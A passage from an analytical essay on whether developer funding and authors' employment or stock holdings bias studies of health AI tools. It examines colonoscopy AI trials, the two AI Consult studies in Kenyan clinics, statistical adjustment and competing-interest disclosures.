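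The colonoscopy trials are a better test because there are more of them and all are randomised. Their main outcome is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Across all 48 trials, ten of the 16 products raised this rate significantly. When Shinozaki and colleagues removed the trials with company ties, only two products, CADEYE and GI Genius, still raised it significantly.

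Removing 29 of 48 trials makes any estimate less certain, so company ties did not necessarily produce the other eight results. The result for a product called Eagle-Eye, for example, lost significance even though its only trial stayed in. The statistical model uses all the trials together to estimate how much results vary, so removing trials of other products can widen the margin of error for this one.

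Adding up the patients in Shinozaki and colleagues' list of trials gives a cruder but more direct comparison:

| Trials | Number of trials | Detection rate with AI | Detection rate without AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All products, company tie | 29 | 46.1% | 39.9% | 1.15 |
| All products, no tie | 19 | 43.8% | 36.2% | 1.21 |
| GI Genius, company tie | 7 | 53.7% | 48.7% | 1.10 |
| GI Genius, no tie | 4 | 53.0% | 43.5% | 1.22 |
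| CADEYE, company tie | 6 | 47.0% | 41.2% | 1.14 |
| CADEYE, no tie | 6 | 54.7% | 43.8% | 1.25 |

If company ties inflated results, the trials with ties should show the bigger benefit, and they show a slightly smaller one. The gap could easily be chance, and simple totals ignore differences between countries, patients and doctors. The trials with ties also had higher detection rates without AI, which left less room for improvement. Still, these figures give no sign that company involvement made the software look better. (One of the review's own authors works in a department endowed by Fujifilm, which makes CADEYE.)

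Companies may have the least room to influence results in randomised trials with a fairly clear-cut outcome. Most health AI studies are not like that, so the colonoscopy figures can't be generalised to benchmarks or retrospective accuracy tests.

An older review of software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays is a good example of how such comparisons can mislead. Harris, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review of the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-based computer programs*, separated 40 studies about building the software from 13 that evaluated finished software on patients. The software's creators wrote or funded all 40 of the first group and nine of the 13 in the second. Accuracy was much higher in the first group, with a median "area under the curve" of 0.88 compared with 0.75. (This is the chance that the software scores a random patient with the disease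 above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Although the creators were testing their own software, commercial interest can't explain much of the difference in results, because most of the software wasn't on sale. Their tests were also easier. In 32 of the 40 development studies, the researchers either trained and tested the software on the same image collections or didn't say which they had used. Most also judged the software against a human reader's opinion instead of a laboratory test.

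Spin is common in medical AI research as a whole. In Yuan and Tan's *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, 56% of 423 studies published in 2023 had abstract conclusions that focused selectively on significant results. Yuan and Tan recorded each study's funding and competing interests, so they could quickly compare studies with and without company ties, but their conference abstract doesn't report that comparison.

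### Why a link would not prove bias

Researchers who study drug trials disagree about whether their figures prove bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) quotes Lisa Bero, senior author of the Cochrane review, as calling the review "definitive evidence" that drug-company funding biases results. The researchers who studied the most-cited trials said their figures don't necessarily prove industry bias, according to Scimex. I agree with the second view when the only evidence is a risk ratio, because several other things could produce it.

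Companies' studies may report better results because the products they test are better. A company that has already tried its software on its own stored images will usually pay for a trial only if the software did well. Outside researchers test whatever their hospital has bought or is considering buying, including products that their makers would never have put through a trial.

Companies may also run larger trials. Suppose a product really raises a detection rate from 40% to 46%. A trial with 250 patients in each group has about a 27% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit, while one with 1,000 in each group has about a 77% chance. If companies ran the large trials and universities the small ones, company trials would find a significant benefit nearly three times as often, even without bias. Comparing the size of the benefit instead of counting significant results would avoid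 this problem. Nineteen papers in the Cochrane review reported on the size of the benefit, but in such different ways that Lundh and colleagues couldn't combine them.

A company can mislead buyers by funding comparisons it expects its product to win, such as one against an outdated rival. Even though each study is fair, a hospital that reads ten of them will get the wrong idea of how the product compares with the alternatives.

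Leaving failures unpublished can mislead readers in the same way, even when most failures are published. Suppose half of all studies turn out well, whoever runs them, and outsiders publish everything. If companies publish all their successes but leave out about four in ten of their failures, roughly 63% of their published studies will be favourable. That alone would produce a risk ratio close to Cochrane's 1.27.

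Only 101 of 1,106 completed AI studies on a trial registry had published results there, according to Informa Connect's *Study raises transparency concerns about clinical trials involving AI*. The figure isn't limited to company trials, and some of the missing results may be in journals.

In the Cochrane review, the conclusions of company-sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). This is hard to explain innocently, because better products and larger trials can't account for a mismatch between what a study found and what its authors wrote about it. But the finding rests on only six papers.

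The fracture and colonoscopy figures, the most direct evidence available, don't yet show that company involvement has biased results. *Artificial intelligence in breast imaging*, an article in German, nevertheless argues that software makers' influence has a demonstrable effect. It describes companies buying images from centres outside universities, where outsiders can't check the labels, and then validating the software with a university partner while company employees join the author list. This arrangement could well introduce bias.

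To rule out that companies just test better products, researchers need studies of the same version of the same product on similar patients, some with the company involved and some without. The GI Genius and CADEYE rows in the table come close, but the trials rarely reported which version they used. Only 35 of the 131 eye-care studies did. To find out whether companies hide failures, researchers need a complete list of the studies that companies started, with the results of each. To check whether companies chose questions their products were likely to do well on, and whether trial sizes differed, they need the original plans, which show the comparator and the intended number of patients.

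It would also help to test many products on one set of images that none of the companies has seen. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* did this with a new library of chest X-rays, checking the products' results against a laboratory test. Six of the 12 products performed as well as an expert reader. Researchers could next compare each product's score with the figures its own company had published. If all 12 scores fell by about the same amount, the new images would probably just be harder, but that explanation would be much less convincing if scores fell most for products that only their makers had tested.

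## One clinical tool, two studies: AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult checks clinicians' notes for mistakes during the visit. In 2025, two teams tested nearly the same version of it in the same Kenyan clinics, less than six months apart. OpenAI, whose model runs inside the tool, paid for and co-wrote one study and had no role in the other. Comparing these studies comes closer to isolating the effect of a developer's involvement than comparing studies of different products would, though they also differed in other ways.

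The clinics belong to Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As the clinical officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult sends the notes, without names, to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that the clinician must read before continuing, but they can ignore the advice. Penda designed the tool with the supplier of its record system, and the tool runs on OpenAI's model, so Penda and OpenAI are both developers.

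### The study OpenAI paid for

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda.

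The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the error figures come from a random sample of 5,666 visits that doctors rated, and the main results use only the part of that sample from March onwards. (The total also seems to be a slip. The two groups in the paper add up to 39,579, and swapping two digits in the size of the larger group produces the published figure.)

OpenAI selected the 108 doctors who rated the visits, 29 of them from Kenya. The raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, or even that the study was about AI, so they couldn't have favored the tool to please OpenAI. They often disagreed with each other: agreement between pairs of raters on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But random disagreement affects the ratings of both groups of clinicians and tends to hide a real difference, so it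 isn't a reason to think the 13% figure is too high.

Raters found treatment errors in a surprisingly high share of visits, about 57% without the tool and 49% with it (calculated from the published figures). UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a short commentary from a university team that works on diagnosis, warns that the unusually high starting rates and a non-standard measure may have inflated the reductions. This matters most for the estimate that AI Consult would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 Penda visits a year. If many of the errors that raters counted were small, many of the prevented errors would be small too.

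A more basic problem is that the raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who always asked how often a child had vomited, but only started writing it down because of an alert, would get a better rating without giving better care. Fuller notes cannot explain all of the gain, since raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) instead used laboratory tests and on-site doctors to judge care plans made with and without a model's help at two Nigerian clinics.

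Penda also did a lot to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, clinicians often ignored the red alerts. Penda then appointed "peer champions", coached individuals, praised those who used the tool well, and told each clinician how their share of unresolved red alerts ranked against their colleagues'. That share fell from 35–40% of visits to 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the other group, where the software logged alerts without showing them. In the first month the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily be chance. So the 13% is the effect of the software together with a management campaign that the comparison group didn't get. (Penda also made the software faster during the first month, so the campaign may not explain all of the improvement.)

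Penda staff phoned patients eight days after the visit to ask how they were. Of the patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Fewer than 40% of patients answered, and Korom and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They report the result in the introduction and the body of the paper, but not in the abstract. In the abstract, they do report a survey in which every clinician with the tool said it had improved their care, but they don't mention there that 21 of the 57 hadn't responded.

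### The trial funded by the Gates Foundation

Four days after that study ended, a second team began enrolling patients at all 16 clinics. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the study, and its sponsor was PATH, a global health nonprofit based in Seattle.

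The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis or a life-threatening event. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event.

Of the 9,691 patients enrolled, 9,347 were in the main analysis. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of the 4,654 whose clinician did not (2.0%). After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore didn't show that the tool helped or harmed patients.

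The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement on narrower measures of what clinicians did, such as prescribing antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly or treating high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement.

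| | OpenAI-funded study | Gates-funded trial |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Errors that raters found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Raters | 108 doctors selected by OpenAI | Six Kenyan family physicians |
| Who didn't know which clinicians had the tool | Raters | Raters, patients and the staff phoning them |
| Coaching and incentives | Extensive from March | None added for the trial |
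| Patients reached for follow-up | About 39% | About 99% |
| Registration | No registration number in the paper | Public registry |
| Size of effect the study was built to detect | Not stated | Halving of treatment failure |

The trial was better designed to test whether patients benefit. In March 2025, before enrolment began, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) described the planned outcome, a count of patients who had to come back or needed emergency care.

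Unlike OpenAI's study, the trial also tested the tool without coaching clinicians to use it. They fully followed the advice in about 20% of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, partly followed it in 57%, and ignored it in the rest. The panel considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. In OpenAI's study, clinicians with the tool typically spent 16 minutes on a visit and the others 13, while in the trial the typical visit took 11 minutes in both groups. The difference would make sense if coached clinicians spent more time dealing with alerts. A clinic that plans to install the software without a campaign like Penda's should probably give the trial more weight.

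Some of the trial's comparison group had probably already learned from AI Consult. Penda had offered its clinicians an earlier version in 2024, and many of the 103 clinicians probably took part in the OpenAI-funded study just before the trial. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts over time, which they interpret as learning. If the learning lasted, the difference between the trial's two groups would be smaller than in clinics that had never used the tool.

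The two studies may also have used different models. OpenAI's study used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, while Agweyu and colleagues report using the May 2025 release. The trial started in April, so either the model changed partway through or the label is imprecise.

### Two checks of the earlier version

Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen answers from the 2024 version of AI Consult, scoring each from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 answers a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and couldn't assess the remaining answer because the notes had too little detail. The team found no unsafe answers, which gave Penda the confidence to develop the tool further.

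In a later study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians review 1,469 records from the same version of the tool. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared, fully or partly, in the clinician's final notes. According to follow-up reviews, no patient was harmed as a result.

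If 7.8% of answers were harmful by Penda's standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would be 0.922^99, or about 1 in 3,000. So the two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or looked at different kinds of answers. A single score for the whole answer can hide one bad recommendation, but the panel answered a separate question about harm. Most of the harmful recommendations were also minor. The panel had major safety concerns about only 2.5% of the answers, and at that rate Penda's team would have had about an 8% chance of seeing none.

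A small sample and a crude scale were enough to produce a reassuring result, even if Penda's staff were unbiased. But an organisation that wants to launch its own product has less reason to seek a harsher test. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) repeated the finding of no harmful answers when it announced the larger study.

### How 1.08 became 0.77

In the trial's raw counts, treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, but a statistical model gave an odds ratio of 0.77, meaning that the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. Both results are correct, and they point in opposite directions because they were calculated differently.

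The crude odds ratio uses only the counts. With the tool, treatment failed for 102 patients and didn't fail for 4,591. Without it, treatment failed for 94 and didn't fail for 4,560.

(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 0.02222 ÷ 0.02061 ≈ 1.08

So the crude odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. The model allows for the fact that some clinics and clinicians have more failures than others, whether or not they use AI. In simplified form it is

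log(odds of failure) = a + b × tool + clinic + clinician

Here "tool" is 1 for patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 0 for the rest. The last two terms raise or lower the odds for each clinic and each clinician. The adjusted odds ratio is e^b, so a ratio of 0.77 means b is about −0.26.

Adjusting for the clinic can reverse the result because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians, not patients, and they don't describe balancing the groups within each clinic.

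Suppose Zimmerman's patients are sicker, so more of them come back whatever the clinician does. The table uses the real patient counts from these two clinics, but the failure counts are invented because the paper doesn't list failures by clinic.

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) | 16 of 401 (4.0%) |
| Pipeline | 0 of 90 (0%) | 6 of 585 (1.0%) |
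| Both together | 33 of 1,178 (2.8%) | 22 of 986 (2.2%) |

In this example the tool does better at each clinic and worse overall, because most of the patients who had it were at the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A model that compares patients within the same clinic would favour the tool, and it would be right to. Something similar probably happened in the trial, where the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. (This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.)

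The clinician term keeps a few busy clinicians with unusual results from dominating the total. It also makes the confidence interval more realistic, since 100 patients of one clinician provide less information about the tool than 100 patients spread across many clinicians. The model can't compare the same clinician with and without AI Consult, because each clinician was in only one group.

Adjusting in this way is normal for a trial that randomises clinicians, and the adjusted figure is the better estimate. However, the choice of model makes some difference. When Agweyu and colleagues also adjusted for factors such as the patient's age and the time of day, the odds ratio was 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03, p = 0.07), closer to significance. Their analysis plan is public, so readers can check which model was supposed to be the main one. In OpenAI's study, where Penda had split the clinicians within each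 clinic, a similar adjustment only changed the reduction in treatment errors from 12.7% to 12.2%.

None of these odds ratios rules out that the tool has no effect on treatment failure. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that wasn't statistically significant because failures were rare, but there were eight more failures with the tool than without it. A more accurate report would have given the adjusted estimate as 23% lower odds, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

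The trial was also too small to detect an effect of that size. The team planned it on the assumption that the tool would halve treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. If the tool lowers the odds of treatment failure by 23%, a trial of this size would have only about a 27% chance of a significant result, using the team's own allowance for patients sharing a clinician. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the trial's senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

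### Reading the trial's competing-interest statement

The competing-interest statement first discloses that two authors, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda Health, which it describes as "the healthcare organization in which the trial was conducted". Penda also helped to design the product, according to the section on code availability, which says that anyone who wants to use the whole system commercially should write to Korom and negotiate. Someone who read only the competing-interest statement wouldn't realise that the two authors had a stake in the tool as well as in the organisation that hosted the trial.

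OpenAI gave Penda in-kind support: cloud computing credits and technical guidance for developing and optimising AI Consult. This support was for the product, not the trial, and the statement doesn't include its value. It could still affect how far the results apply elsewhere, because a clinic that sets up a similar tool without OpenAI's advice might end up with a worse one.

The authors then state that Penda had decided to use OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered the support. This addresses the concern that Penda chose the model because of the free credits. It doesn't show that the model was the best available, which the trial wasn't designed to test.

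The most important declaration for the result is that OpenAI had no role in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation, writing or decision to publish. According to the acknowledgements, neither did the Gates Foundation. Agweyu and colleagues also list who did each job. The three people who planned and ran the statistical analysis worked for research institutes and universities. Penda's staff helped design the study and extracted the data from the clinics' records.

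At the end of the statement, the other authors declare no competing interests. One of them, Najib Adan, works for Penda, as his affiliation shows. Mateen is PATH's chief AI officer and told NPR that he is working to introduce the tool globally. He would presumably have preferred a positive result, although this isn't the usual kind of financial interest.

Korom, Kiptinness and Adan also co-wrote the OpenAI-funded study. The trial paper cites that study in support of its own findings on documentation and describes the tool as "almost identical", but doesn't mention there or in the competing-interest statement that OpenAI funded the study. So the two papers are less separate than their funding suggests. The trial is independent of OpenAI, which is useful to know, but it isn't independent even in the basic sense, because Penda's employees co-wrote the paper.

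### Similar findings, different headlines

The two studies had similar results on the outcomes that both measured. Doctors rated clinicians' notes more highly when the clinicians had AI Consult, including for diagnosis and treatment. If anything, the trial found the larger improvement, with odds ratios for a better rating of about 1.7. The error rates in OpenAI's study imply that the odds of avoiding an error were about 1.3 times as high with the tool, for both diagnosis and treatment. The scales differ, so the difference may not be meaningful, but it gives no reason to think that OpenAI's involvement inflated the ratings. Neither study showed that patients did better with the tool.

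The papers differ mainly in which result they put first. Korom and colleagues lead with the errors and leave the patients' recovery out of the abstract, which is a mild form of spin. Agweyu and colleagues report the treatment failures first in the trial's abstract and don't mention the better notes there. A reader who saw only the two abstracts could easily think the studies contradicted each other.

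There is a case for leading with the errors, but the abstract should also have reported patients' recovery and explained why it is hard to improve. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so even a large improvement in care may hardly change how many recover. Patients can also be poor judges of their care. In OpenAI's study, 7.9% of those who received inappropriate medication went elsewhere for more treatment, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication, perhaps because the first group got the drugs they wanted. Reporting recovery and explaining the result would have taken one more sentence. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2026), a conference abstract of the same study, does include patients' recovery.

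OpenAI's choice of headline affected what the public heard. Its announcement said that clinicians using the tool "made fewer errors" and reported the patient outcomes much further down. Two weeks later, a Kenyan news site ran the story as *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025) and wrongly said that *Nature Medicine* had published the study. The journal published the trial almost a year later.

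The trial's publicity was selective too, even without a company's press office. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports a secondary outcome in its headline and the lack of a clear benefit for patients in the line below. The trial's abstract calls AI assistance "safe", but Agweyu and colleagues caution in the discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or went to hospital, and the confidence interval runs from 70% lower odds with the tool to almost double the odds.

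## What a disclosure of employment and stock tells the reader

Most competing-interest statements are much shorter than the one in the AI Consult trial. In Google's medical AI papers, the authors usually state that Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and that they are employees who "may own stock as part of the standard compensation package". *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), which is about having doctors supervise AMIE, uses that sentence for all its authors.

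The wording of the disclosure varies a little between papers. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) lists the twelve Alphabet employees by name. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) states that all its authors "are (or were)" employees, so readers can't tell who has left. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), a preprint from November, has a disclosure that covers whichever authors work for Alphabet, so readers have to work out which ones do.

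The word "may" is the weakest part of such a disclosure, since it covers both someone with no shares and someone with millions of dollars' worth. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, a peer-reviewed Google paper from 2025, states more firmly that sixteen of its authors are current or past Google employees who "own Alphabet stock". Google funded the work, and its employees took part in the design, data collection, analysis and writing.

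The study that disclosed sixteen shareholders found that Google's software for identifying skin conditions did worse than dermatologists on photographs from 22 Californian clinics. A reader who saw the shareholdings might have expected a more favourable result. On photographs that clinicians had taken, the software's top three suggestions included the right condition in 74% of cases, compared with 79% for the dermatologists. On patients' own photographs, the figures were 71% and 87%. The team then retrained the software with some of the clinics' images, which raised its accuracy by about 13 percentage points. Google has an interest in showing that it can fix such a problem, but the paper still reports that the software initially did worse than the dermatologists.

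### What a job at the developer implies

Employees usually get their salary whatever a study finds. They still face pressure because managers later decide who gets promoted and which teams keep their budget, and a good result for the product tends to help with both. People who have spent years building something also tend to believe in it, even if they own no stock.

Working for a company can also make a researcher more cautious. A large company has a lot to lose if a health claim turns out to be false, and a researcher who wants to work elsewhere later needs a good reputation.

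An employer may also be able to stop a paper from being published. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. The rules were meant to keep competitors from benefiting, according to Fortune (2026). The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News wrote that, according to researchers, the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding criticism of a rival doesn't make Google's products look better, so general caution may explain the rules as well as marketing does.

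These reports are about AI research in general and don't mention medical papers. But DeepMind staff worked on some of the medical papers above, and the standard disclosure sentence doesn't show whether anyone at the company could have blocked their publication. This matters even if every author is honest and owns no shares, because the company could still keep its failures unpublished.

### Shares, restricted stock units and options

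Large listed technology companies often pay employees partly in restricted stock units, which turn into shares when they vest. Employees can usually then sell the shares. An author could therefore have sold all their shares by the day a paper comes out and still be due another $200,000 worth over the next three years. It isn't clear whether "may own stock" includes units that haven't vested.

Stock options are more sensitive to good news. Suppose an employee has the right to buy shares at $10 and the price is now $11. Buying a share and selling it at once would make $1. If a successful study raises the price by 20%, to $13.20, the profit becomes $3.20, more than three times as much. If a bad study lowers the price by 20%, to $8.80, the employee simply doesn't buy, and has lost only the $1. Someone who owned an ordinary share would gain or lose $2.20. The option holder has as much to gain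 as the shareholder but less to lose, which makes a risky claim more tempting. (An option with years left to run is worth more than this simple sum suggests, but it is still lopsided.)

Founders usually get their shares when the company is worth almost nothing, and often own a large part of it. They can't easily sell their shares while the company is private, and the value on paper depends on what the last investors paid. Much of a founder's wealth may be in that one company.

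Some authors distinguish stock from stock options. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* tests software that looks for heart attacks in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The founder and chief executive of the developer, Medical AI, declares stock, and an executive director declares options. Four other employees "hold stock or stock options", which is vague because stock and options are quite different positions.

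In *Enhancing urothelial carcinoma diagnosis with artificial intelligence–integrated urine cytology*, Lajara, Cuda and colleagues tested software that helps find cancer cells in urine. Six of the 12 authors work for the developer, AIxMed, and one of the six reports owning stock. The other five may have no equity, or they may have options that they don't count as stock. The list of author contributions is more informative because it shows that two of the AIxMed employees did all the formal analysis.

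### What a study could be worth to an author

A rough measure of an author's financial exposure is the value of their equity multiplied by the percentage change in its price that the study might cause.

| | Employee of a very large company | Founder of a start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Value of equity | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Price change the study might cause | 0.1% | 20% |
| Possible gain | $300 | $200,000 |

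The founder has a little over three times as much equity as the employee but stands to gain 667 times as much. Both authors could truthfully declare that they "own stock in the company".

Even 0.1% is probably too high for the large company, because if it were worth $3 trillion, a single paper would have to add $3 billion to its value. For a start-up with one product, 20% is plausible, because a good study might persuade an investor or a large hospital group to sign a deal, though a small pilot might make no difference.

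For the employee, career incentives probably matter more than the stock. Suppose a promotion is worth $50,000 a year, and a successful study raises the employee's chance of getting it by ten percentage points. That increase is worth $5,000 a year on average, nearly 17 times the possible gain on the stock. The standard sentence mentions the stock explicitly, but readers have to infer the larger incentive from the word "employees".

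University researchers want promotions too, but a professor can make a name by showing that a well-known product fails, which is less likely to advance someone at the company that sells it. A founder usually gains both money and career standing from a favourable result. The AI Consult authors with options in Penda Health are probably somewhere between the professor and the founder, since Penda is a small organisation but AI Consult is only one part of its work.

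To work out a real author's financial incentive, a reader would need to know how much equity the author has and when the author can sell it. An author whose shares vest next month benefits from a good first reaction to the paper, while one who has to wait three years has more reason to care whether the product works.

Bonuses could easily matter more than either. If the large company paid the employee $20,000 for launching the product, the $300 would hardly matter. Authors seldom mention how their bonuses work, though one line would be enough. For *Priorities of people living with Alzheimer's and care partners*, which isn't about AI, an advocacy group hired a research firm, whose employees state that their pay is "unconnected to the studies on which they work". The paper's authors from the drug companies Eli Lilly, AbbVie and Genentech declare only that they "may hold shares and/or stock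 options", so vague wording isn't limited to technology companies.

### When "no funding" means company funding

A funding statement can be true and still mislead. The DR. INFO pilot has nine authors, who all declare that they received no financial support from any organisation for the work. In the next sentence, all nine declare that they are employed by Synduct, which makes DR. INFO. Five are co-founders, two are founding engineers and two are medical advisers.

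The two declarations are compatible if Synduct made no separate payment for the study. But all nine helped to design it, and if they did so as part of their jobs, Synduct was paying for the study through their salaries. Sorting studies by the funding line alone would put this one, and most of the eye-care studies with company ties, among the studies with no industry money.

Corga da Silva and colleagues don't mention shares in their disclosures. Readers can guess that the five co-founders own a good part of Synduct, so "co-founder" is more informative than "employment". Start-ups often give equity to early engineers and advisers too, but readers can't tell whether Synduct did.

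*Adoption, usability and perceived clinical value* (Tytler, 2025) evaluates iatroX, an AI tool that answers British clinicians' questions from medical guidelines. According to the funding statement, which begins "No external funding", iatroX paid for the platform's operations. Tytler, the only author, is the founder and lead developer of iatroX and has equity in the company that runs it. The paper discloses all of this clearly at the end, but the first page lists Tytler's affiliations as the NHS and the University of Cambridge, so a reader who stopped there would take the study for an outside evaluation.

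Tytler was the paper's only author. A co-author with no stake in iatroX might have questioned the title, which refers to a "1,223-respondent user survey", although an author without equity could have written the same title. The survey had 1,223 answers, and one user could answer several questions. Each question went to only a few people. The finding that 86% of users consider iatroX useful comes from 58 answers, and the finding that 93% would use it again comes from 15. The eight questions in the table of key results had 315 answers in total. Tytler acknowledges that the samples for each question were small and that the study didn't check whether the tool's answers were correct.

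### Whether authors' stock and jobs go with better results

The most detailed evidence comes from clinical trials in general medicine. In *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) examined 509 randomised trials published in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* between January 2013 and September 2015. Each trial had a yes-or-no primary outcome, such as whether a patient survived, and counted as positive if the new treatment did significantly better on that outcome. One of the two researchers judged this before looking at who had paid for the trial or what its authors had declared, and the other checked the data.

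The table includes the figures for trials without each tie, calculated from the published totals.

| Authors' ties to the funding company | Trials | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author declared stock | 81 | 61 (75%) |
| No author declared stock | 428 | 172 (40%) |
| At least one author was an employee | 126 | 82 (65%) |
| No author was an employee | 383 | 151 (39%) |

These groups overlap a lot because company-funded trials tend to have both employees and shareholders as authors. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado therefore used a statistical model that included the different ties and the source of funding together. Only stock was still linked to positive results, with an odds ratio of 3.53 (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 7.86). If 40% of trials without shareholding authors were positive, this odds ratio would mean that about 70% of trials with them were positive, with a confidence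 interval of about 52% to 84%.

The odds ratio for employment fell from 2.86 to 0.79 after the adjustment, so having an employee as an author was no longer associated with positive results. But the interval, from 0.32 to 1.96, includes a large effect in either direction. Companies alone funded 148 of the trials. Of these, 76% had an employee among the authors and 50% had a shareholder, so the model had limited information for separating the effects of employment and shareholding. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado advise caution for this reason.

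A simpler check is to look only at those 148 trials. Exactly half, 74, had an author who held stock. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado don't report how many of the 74 were positive, but a minimum can be worked out from their other figures. The other seven trials with a stockholding author had mixed funding. Even if all seven were positive, at least 54 of the 74 (73%) must have been positive too. Since 93 of the 148 trials were positive, that leaves at most 39 positive trials among the 74 without a stockholding author (53%). So the gap was at least 20 percentage points even among trials with the same type of funding.

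That still doesn't show that stock influenced the results. The model didn't include trial size, disease or comparator. Companies may put their own senior people, who are more likely to own stock, on the late trials of their most promising drugs. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado also point out that leading journals may publish the first big trials of new treatments, which tend to show larger effects than later ones. Their study could include only the stock that authors declared.

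They argue that stock is different from other ties, such as fees, because a positive trial can directly increase its value. This argument is more convincing for drugs than for most health AI. A decisive drug trial can move even a large company's share price by several per cent, while a paper on a chatbot is unlikely to. If stock influences authors, the effect should be strongest where a study could greatly change their wealth. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado couldn't test this, because they recorded whether authors had stock but not how much.

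The evidence on employment is mixed. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado cite a 2016 study by Smilowitz, Pirmohamed and Weisz of devices used in interventional cardiology, such as those for opening blocked arteries. It found that studies with industry employees among their authors were more likely to report favourable outcomes. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado do not say how much more likely, and they suggest that their own result differs because they adjusted for other ties. They also cite a 2013 study of major cardiovascular trials that found no link between authors' stock and favourable results, possibly because fewer authors declared their stock then.

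In newer data from *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 301 of 329 trials with an industry-affiliated author favoured the sponsor's product (91%), compared with 63 of 80 without one (79%). These figures aren't adjusted for stock ownership or any other factor, and most of the trials with industry authors were probably funded only by industry. When company employees alone did the analysis, 93% of trials were favourable, compared with 87% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

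None of these studies looked at AI products, so for now the case for taking authors' stock holdings seriously in health AI rests mainly on the drug and device trials and on common sense about incentives.

### Whether authors should disclose amounts

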